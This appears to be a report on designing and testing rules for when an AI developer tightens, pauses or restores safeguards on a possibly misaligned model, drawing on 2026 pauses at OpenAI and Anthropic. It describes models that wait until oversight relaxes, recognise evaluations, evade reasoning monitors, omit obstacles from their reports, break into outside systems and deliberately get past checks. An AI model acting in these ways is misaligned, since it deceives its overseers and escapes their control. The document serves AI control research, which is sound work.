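Most of the work in testing a rule is varying its assumptions. The FDA published a separate draft on Bayesian trials in January 2026. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes the draft's main requirements as explicit criteria for success, well-justified starting beliefs and an evaluation of performance in advance. According to Becaris Publishing, the draft also recommends trying other plausible starting beliefs and checking whether the data conflict with the chosen ones. A developer should vary its assumptions together as well as one at a time, because a rule may still work if the chance of catching harm is lower than assumed, or if the amount of harm is larger, but fail if both are true.

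Averaging over all these cases would hide the ones that matter, and nobody could defend the weights. But if the developer judges by the worst plausible case, the result depends heavily on which cases it counts as plausible. It will always pause the model if it includes every disaster it can imagine, and always relax the safeguards if it leaves out the awkward cases. It should therefore write down the range for each number, with reasons, before it sees any results.

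### What to measure

The simulation should report how much work the model completes, because a rule can avoid all harm by preventing all work. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents that kept verifying everything their teammates did were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. Constant checks could similarly cause an AI deployment to miss its deadlines without preventing any harm.

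For misaligned models, the main measure is the harm they do before the safeguards tighten. The average harm isn't enough, because catching a model can take much longer than average. If the developer has a 5% chance each week of catching a model that has started to act, catching it takes 20 weeks on average, but more than 58 weeks in 1 case in 20. The FDA draft suggests reporting the minimum and maximum as well as the average for a similar reason.

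The developer should also record how much harm occurred in tasks it did not audit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that audits as rarely as possible while keeping the share of an AI's errors that go unaudited below a set limit. The developer can easily calculate this share in a simulation because it knows where the errors are. The share can reveal, for example, that a rule audits a reasonable number of tasks but that most of those tasks are harmless.

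False alarms need a realistic mix of good and bad behaviour. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares auditing every action with auditing only those that a cheap filter selects:

| | Audit everything | Audit selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs found | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

Selective auditing also used 69% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. The test set contained 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, whereas a real deployment might have 1 harmful task in 1,000. At these rates, auditing everything would produce about 118 false flags for each harmful task, and selective auditing about 59. A developer that tested only on the balanced set could easily overlook how many engineers it would need to investigate the flags.

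The last measure is whether the rule's credences are accurate. Among simulated models to which the rule assigns a 10% credence of misalignment, about 10% should be misaligned. Suppose the developer simulates 1,000 models, of which 900 are aligned, 50 do harm in 1 task in 1,000 from the start, and 50 wait to do harm until the safeguards relax. The rule assumes that every misaligned model does harm from the start at that rate and that auditors notice half of the harm. After two weeks, leaving accidents aside, the models with a clean record are the 900 aligned ones, about 18 of those that do harm from the start, and all 50 that wait. So 68 of the 968 are misaligned, or about 7%, while the rule gives 3.9%. With a threshold of 5%, the rule would relax the safeguards on this group even though the actual share of misaligned models is above the threshold.

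In a real deployment, nobody knows which models are misaligned, but the developer can check the rule's weekly forecasts against the incidents that occur. If a misaligned model has an incident in 40.6% of weeks and an aligned one in 2%, a 10% credence that the model is misaligned implies a 5.9% chance of an incident next week. Frequent incidents after low forecasts are a warning. Accurate forecasts are less reassuring, because a waiting model produces the same record as an aligned one. The simulation therefore has to include waiting models.

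### A 50-week comparison

In the earlier table for the coding model, light safeguards cost 1 unit a week and medium ones cost 5. If a misaligned model is acting, each week adds 100 units of harm under light safeguards or 20 under medium ones. One developer keeps medium safeguards for 50 weeks, and another switches to light ones after two clean weeks.

If the model is aligned and has no accidents, fixed medium safeguards cost 50 × 5, or 250 units. The adaptive rule costs 2 × 5 + 48 × 1, or 58 units, so it saves 192 units.

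Now suppose the model is misaligned and starts to act once the safeguards relax. Each week costs 101 units under light safeguards, compared with 25 under medium ones, so the adaptive rule costs 76 more per week until the developer catches the model. After that, the calculation treats the two options as equal. If catching it takes *T* weeks, the expected gain from the adaptive rule at a credence of 10% is:

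0.9 × 192 − 0.1 × 76 × *T* = 172.8 − 7.6*T*

The rule is a net benefit if *T* is less than about 23 weeks. If the harms are ten times larger, the difference is 796 units a week instead of 76, and the limit on *T* falls to about two weeks.

The calculation uses 10%, although the rule would have lowered the credence to 3.9% after two clean weeks. A waiting model was certain to produce those two clean weeks, so they are no evidence that the model isn't waiting. With 3.9%, the limit on *T* would be about 62 weeks, which is longer than the deployment, so the rule would seem worthwhile even if the developer never caught the model.

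Nobody can know *T* in advance, but the developer can estimate its weekly chance of catching a model that is acting. In the following table, *T* is the average number of weeks out of the remaining 48 in which the model acts:

| Weekly chance of catching the model | Average *T* | Expected gain | Expected gain with tenfold harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 weeks | 154 | −26 |
| 5% | 18.3 weeks | 34 | −1,283 |
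| 0.5% | 42.8 weeks | −152 | −3,232 |

If 0.5% is plausible, this rule fails the test even with the original harm figures. The developer could then keep more audits in place while safeguards are light. If these cost 1 more unit a week and raise the chance of catching the model from 0.5% to 10%, the expected result changes from a loss of 152 units to a gain of about 53. If the developer would have had a 40% chance of catching the model anyway, the extra audits cost it at most about 43 units, which seems reasonable for a rule that works in both cases.

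The sum leaves out several things, and most of them count against relaxing:

- An aligned model that has accidents in 2% of weeks will have about one in 50 weeks. If that brings back medium safeguards for eight weeks, the adaptive rule costs about 90 units instead of 58, and the limit on *T* falls to about 19 weeks.
- A strategic model might never act under fixed medium safeguards. The adaptive rule then costs 96 more units a week instead of 76, and the limit is 18 weeks. With the accidents as well, it is 15.
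- The sum assumes that the developer catches the model only once. If the rule relaxes again after every two clean weeks, a model that the developer catches 40% of the time could act in about 27 of the 48 weeks instead of 2.5. A permanent count of deliberate incidents, like the one behind the limit on uncaught acts, prevents this.
- A single act might do damage that no later tightening can undo.

If the harms are ten times as large, fixed medium safeguards are also the wrong benchmark, because pausing has a lower expected loss than they do at a credence of 10%. Outperforming them would not be a reason to adopt the adaptive rule.

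### When the response does the damage

A simulation contains only the problems that somebody put into it, so the developer also has to try the working software on real data. Han and Qu did this in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (August 2026) for a monitor closely related to an e-process. The monitor tracked software that corrects the output of forecasting models as new data arrive. When the errors seemed to have changed in character, the monitor raised an alarm and the software started to adapt more aggressively.

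In theory, at most 5% of runs should ever have an alarm, provided the order of the observations carries no information. Han and Qu tested three versions of the system on five streams of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity, to which they had added no errors. They used three forecasting models and ran each combination three times, for a total of 135 runs. A 5% limit would allow about 7 runs with an alarm, but all 135 had at least one, and some had more than a thousand.

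The monitor worked as intended on ideal data, raising an alarm in at most 1 run in 60. Han and Qu then ran the complete system on artificial data with random noise but no change to detect, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The software's adaptation had altered the errors that the monitor tracked, though the experiment doesn't show which part was responsible. Two other detectors, applied to the recorded data, also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

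Most of the alarms would have been only a nuisance if the response to them had been harmless. On the weather data, repeated alarms kept the aggressive adaptation going through a short period of large errors. With one forecasting model, the peak error was about 12 times what it was without the monitor. With the other two, the corrections went out of control in all six runs, which Han and Qu had built the system to prevent. They traced the problem to the part of the response that reset the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. No run went out of control when the true values arrived 96 steps later instead of immediately, so a test with only that delay would have missed the problem.

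The most useful component limited how far any one unusual observation could shift the corrections. It reduced the damage from isolated spikes by about a factor of ten, though it had no statistical guarantee. Han and Qu set their criteria for success before the runs, and the complete system failed to meet them with all three forecasting models.

A deployment rule has the same kind of feedback loop, although forecast errors are very different from incidents involving an AI agent. Tighter safeguards change what the model does and how much of it auditors see. Suppose an aligned model makes small slips all the time, and closer audits under medium safeguards find at least one in 80% of weeks. If the rule counts these slips and requires two clean weeks in a row before relaxing safeguards, meeting that requirement will take 30 weeks on average. Tightening would then produce the evidence for staying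 tight, because the same model might have looked almost perfect under light safeguards.

The detector and the response therefore need separate tests. To test the detector, the developer can run it on the records of earlier models that did similar work and count the alarms without acting on them. To test the response, the developer can tighten the safeguards on randomly chosen dates during a pilot, when nothing has prompted the change, and measure how this affects the incident rate and the work completed. If incidents rise after these random tightenings, the rule's likelihood ratios have to depend on the safeguard level.

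### Signs of a failing rule

Constant alarms are the easiest sign to notice. Suppose the developer assumed that an aligned model has an incident in 2% of weeks, and the model has five such weeks out of 50. If the assumption is right and the model is aligned, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Either the model is misaligned or the 2% is wrong, and the developer has to investigate the incidents to find out which. Staff may get used to the alarms and stop investigating.

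A credence that never moves is easier to overlook because it causes no trouble. If the developer assumes that a misaligned model does harm in only 1 task in 100,000, even a year without incidents barely lowers the credence, and the developer in effect has fixed medium safeguards. Assuming that a misaligned model is less stealthy would make the credence move, but the movement would be meaningful only with better audits or more realistic tests. A credence close to zero can also get stuck if the rule doesn't allow for change.

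It is also a bad sign if customers or outside researchers find most of the serious incidents. The developer is then probably noticing a much smaller share of the harm than the rule assumes, which would mean the rule has given too much weight to weeks with no known incidents.

Changing a threshold after the fact is the most serious sign, because it invalidates the testing. Suppose the rule tightens safeguards at 5%, an incident raises the credence to 6%, and the team moves the threshold to 7% because a launch is a week away. The simulations did not cover a rule whose threshold rises before launches. Reclassifying the incident as harmless has the same effect and is harder to detect, unless the developer keeps the original classification in the log.

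People who design and regulate clinical trials also disagree about how strictly to follow a preset rule. The FDA draft generally recommends statistical methods that allow departures from the planned rule, for example when a higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, criticised the draft as inconsistent about how much adherence matters, since a trial's tested performance depends on it. For an AI deployment, a sensible compromise is to let staff tighten safeguards on their own judgement at any time, but relax them only as the tested rule allows. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the developer can write a new version and test it the same way, keeping the old safeguards in force until it passes.

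## Tightening safeguards, pausing and restoring access

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, testing or using a model because of safety concerns, and then had to decide when to continue. Neither company has described a rule for these decisions that it had tested beforehand, but their accounts show what evidence a developer has at the time and how much that evidence establishes.

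### How OpenAI brought back its long-running model

OpenAI paused the limited internal use of its long-running model after incidents in which the model acted outside its restrictions to finish a task. In one incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately getting past a check. OpenAI itself decided to pause use and later to restore access.

OpenAI then found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to do better. It also let its new monitor stop a task and alert the user, who can review what the model did and let it continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited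 access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replays suggest that, with the monitor, OpenAI would now catch actions it had missed before, which limits the harm a misaligned model could do. They are much weaker evidence about the model's disposition than about the monitor, because the monitor could catch the same action whatever led to it.

OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed. It notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same action, and only replays in which the model misbehaves test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. Suppose OpenAI replayed 20 situations, the model misbehaved again in 10, and the monitor caught all 10. A monitor that catches 74% of such actions would catch all 10 about 5% of the time, so OpenAI could be 95% confident only that the monitor's true catch rate is at least 74%. To be equally confident that the rate is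 at least 90%, it would need 29 catches without a miss. The catch rate for new kinds of misbehaviour is probably lower, because OpenAI designed the monitor after studying these cases.

"Low severity" also needs careful interpretation. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. This may have been a clumsy attempt to deal with frozen processes. Still, the lack of damage was partly luck, and what the model attempted matters more for the credence than the outcome.

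The weeks after the restart are better evidence about the model. Misalignment in the broad sense covers any knowing violation, so the original model had already shown it, and the question was whether retraining had removed it. Suppose OpenAI's credence at the restart was 50%, after allowing for how much of the old evidence still applied. Suppose also that "several weeks" means four and that an aligned model would never seriously circumvent the safeguards. The result then depends on how often a misaligned model would do so visibly:

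| Weekly chance of a visible, serious circumvention by a misaligned model | Credence after four clean weeks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 5% | 45% |

The first row would apply to a model that misbehaved as openly as before, and the last row to one that had become more careful. OpenAI can therefore be fairly sure that the old behaviour has not continued unchanged, but it cannot be fairly sure that the model is aligned.

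The number of attempted circumventions would be more informative than the number of successful ones. If the model had tried to get past a safeguard ten times a week and the monitor had stopped every attempt, OpenAI could still truthfully report no serious circumvention, but its credence that the model was misaligned should have risen. I think restoring *limited* access was still reasonable, because better monitoring and narrow access reduce the possible harm even if that credence stays fairly high.

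### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately whether each type of work could resume.

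On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By mid-August, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer.

OpenAI had published a threshold for Astra's capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach the framework's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily, so the decision to slow development remained with the company.

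This threshold depends on what a model can do, not on whether it is misaligned. Reaching it is like raising the estimate of how much harm a misaligned model could do, which can justify stricter safeguards even if the credence that the model is misaligned stays the same. OpenAI named no comparable alignment threshold for pausing or resuming. It said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but not how much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new security and safety requirements in place.

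As work resumed, OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to its more secure systems. This order was sensible because that research can produce evidence for later decisions.

Before releasing Astra in September, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task was very difficult. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried this in 56% of simulated tests without production safeguards, but Astra never did. If a misaligned model had a 56% chance of failing each test independently, it would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of passing ten, so ten passes would almost rule out misalignment. The passes would be much weaker evidence if a misaligned model recognised the tests, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

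OpenAI paused again in September after a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. An AI monitor detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect such incidents, but a single detection doesn't show what share of them it detects.

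The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It said the agents had not found a route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI apparently published no threshold for starting or ending the pause.

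Finding many flaws is a reason to fix them and to expect more. Suppose two teams search independently. The first finds 10 flaws, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to find about 40% of all flaws. If its 8 flaws are 40% of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about 6 unfound. The real number could be higher if the teams are agents running on the same model, because such agents tend to overlook the same flaws. After the repairs, a new search would be better evidence of how many flaws remain than the list of repairs would.

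Outsiders had little chance to examine the decision before it took effect, since OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

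OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

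The evidence for that release was mixed. OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Since it probably recognised more tests, OpenAI would have needed better results to have the same confidence in it.

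### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a public disagreement between the two companies.

At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed narrower pauses of its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It made the decisions to pause itself, apparently without a published threshold for them. Stopping only the riskiest work disrupts less work than stopping everything, but it depends on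 knowing which work is riskiest. That may be hard to judge, since the intrusions happened during tests.

The next pause came without an incident to prompt it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the company's next flagship model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had set a higher safety standard for this model than it could yet meet, and was moving engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring. Smaller research runs continued.

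Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That sets a date for reviewing the decision, but no measurable condition for ending the pause. An unwritten standard will be harder to keep to in January, because the people deciding will know how much the company has already lost through the delay.

### The pressures on the person who has to act

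The direct cost of responding to an incident can be small relative to a developer's revenue. The computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, so the computing cost roughly one to five hours of revenue.

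The larger cost comes from delays to later models. The revenue figure comes from 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It reports that some shareholders were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect releases further ahead. Because its effect on revenue is delayed, a training pause is probably easier to accept than withdrawing a model that customers already use, which would reduce revenue at once.

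A developer that pauses can also lose customers to rivals that keep going. Anthropic once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

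A reasonable argument for the exception is that a pause by a careful company may reduce the total risk very little if a less careful one continues. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. The later pauses show that Anthropic still stops some work voluntarily, but they don't restore the pledge, because a company can decide against a voluntary pause whenever it becomes too expensive.

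Competitors could agree on a common rule. According to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers stay below a shared capability limit until they can monitor their models better. They would agree beforehand on how to measure progress and on what a company must demonstrate before exceeding the limit.

The measurement is difficult. One of Pachocki's candidates is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies test it on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models kept improving, so Pachocki's essay recommends combining several measures. Amodei wants federal law instead, arguing that only law can make every company comply.

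A company also has to convince outsiders that its reason for pausing is genuine. The Yicai article quotes people online who wondered whether "safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. Publishing a threshold before the pause would help, particularly if someone outside the company could check that the model had crossed it.

False alarms are the more immediate problem for the staff on call. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. Suppose a monitor raises 20 urgent alerts a week and 1 in 200 is real. On average, the staff would see one real alert every ten weeks and dismiss nearly 200 false ones in between. Each dismissal may be correct, but after so many, the staff can easily come to expect the next alert to be false too.

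This habit can undo much of the benefit of a good monitor. If the monitor detects 80% of harmful acts and staff wrongly dismiss 5% of those alerts, the developer catches 76% of the acts. If it ends the model's use at the first catch, it should expect at most 0.32 uncaught acts. If repeated false alarms raise the share of wrong dismissals to 30%, the developer catches only 56%, and the limit on expected uncaught acts rises to 0.79. The developer can measure the share of wrong dismissals by mixing alerts about staged incidents with real ones and counting how many of the staged alerts staff dismiss.

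### What a written rule settles in advance

OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts is the clearest written rule in these cases. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Pausing by default means that someone has to justify letting the job continue. Otherwise, a tired engineer would have to justify stopping an expensive job at two in the morning, and might wait for better evidence. The rule also spares the engineer from estimating the cost of a delayed launch, which no one should do in half an hour.

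OpenAI later built part of this arrangement into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives research jobs permission to use a model and can withdraw that permission. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

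Thirty-five seconds is a small part of the total time when people decide whether to stop a model. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes, so a model could continue for about an hour. The Insider reports that the monitor can also order a stop without waiting for staff, which is much faster but makes false alarms more disruptive. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

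OpenAI has been much less specific about how work resumes. For a complete rule, a developer would have to settle at least these points before an incident:

- who can order a pause without approval from anyone responsible for the launch
- what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the deadline
- which tests the model and the safeguards must pass before access returns, including the number of cases
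- how much access returns first, and what has to happen before it grows
- who approves the return, and whether anyone outside the company checks the evidence

In the coding example, two independent serious incidents raise the credence to 98%, and the developer pauses the model. The rule might allow a return to medium safeguards once investigators have explained both incidents, the monitor has caught 29 reproduced actions in a row, and the new evidence has brought the credence below 75%. Time spent paused would not count toward restoring access. A reviewer whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch would confirm that the conditions had been met.

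Such a rule will sometimes fit the situation badly. A new kind of incident may need a test that nobody had thought of, and OpenAI announced during its August pause that it would revise its framework. A developer can add such a test without weakening the rule, but would weaken it by removing a condition because it has become burdensome, since the condition was meant to apply even then.

### Regaining trust after a failure

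Experiments on AI agents give some evidence of how trust recovers when no rule governs it. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, published in June 2026, four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape a room. Each knows the answer to one puzzle. An agent can pay a coin to solve another agent's puzzle itself, or rely on the other agent's answer. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. The same model plays three of the agents, while the fourth follows a script that controls when it is wrong.

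The study measures trust by comparing how often a model checks answers with and without memory of earlier games. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4. The two smaller models showed a weak effect or none.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. When the scripted agent made one mistake in the first game and none in the next ten, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.1 checks a game, compared with 1.3 when the agent never made a mistake and 4.9 when the model had no memory.

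The timing of the mistakes also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent's puzzle after mistakes in the first two games. After mistakes in the first and fifth games, it aimed only 24% there, about what an even spread would give, even though the last mistake was more recent.

A developer shouldn't copy this pattern without knowing why the failures came close together. Two incidents in one week should count for more if the model has changed, but for less if they share a cause. The experiments can't show which response is right for a deployment, because the scripted agent had no aims and never behaved well in order to regain trust. They were also small, with five or ten runs in each of these conditions, and used simple arithmetic puzzles.

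Game-theoretic work that treats trust as reduced monitoring has a similar limitation. Perret and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. In games with a strong temptation to defect and moderate monitoring costs, the strategy of checking less after a few cooperative rounds became the most common, even though some agents used a strategy designed to exploit it.

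But a strategy can spread because it does well on average, even if some of the agents using it do very badly. In these games, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses no more in a round than it would gain from a round of mutual cooperation. A developer can lose far more from one act of sabotage than it gains from a week of good work, and it can't make up the loss through work with many other partners.

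The simulations also assume that an agent never trusts a partner again after catching it defecting, so they don't show what happens when trust is restored. Perret and colleagues think that restoring trust could increase cooperation but could also help exploiters. They point out that an exploiter would first have to cooperate for a long time to regain trust, so exploitation might not be worthwhile. They compare the exploiter to a scheming AI model, which might be patient enough to find the wait worthwhile.
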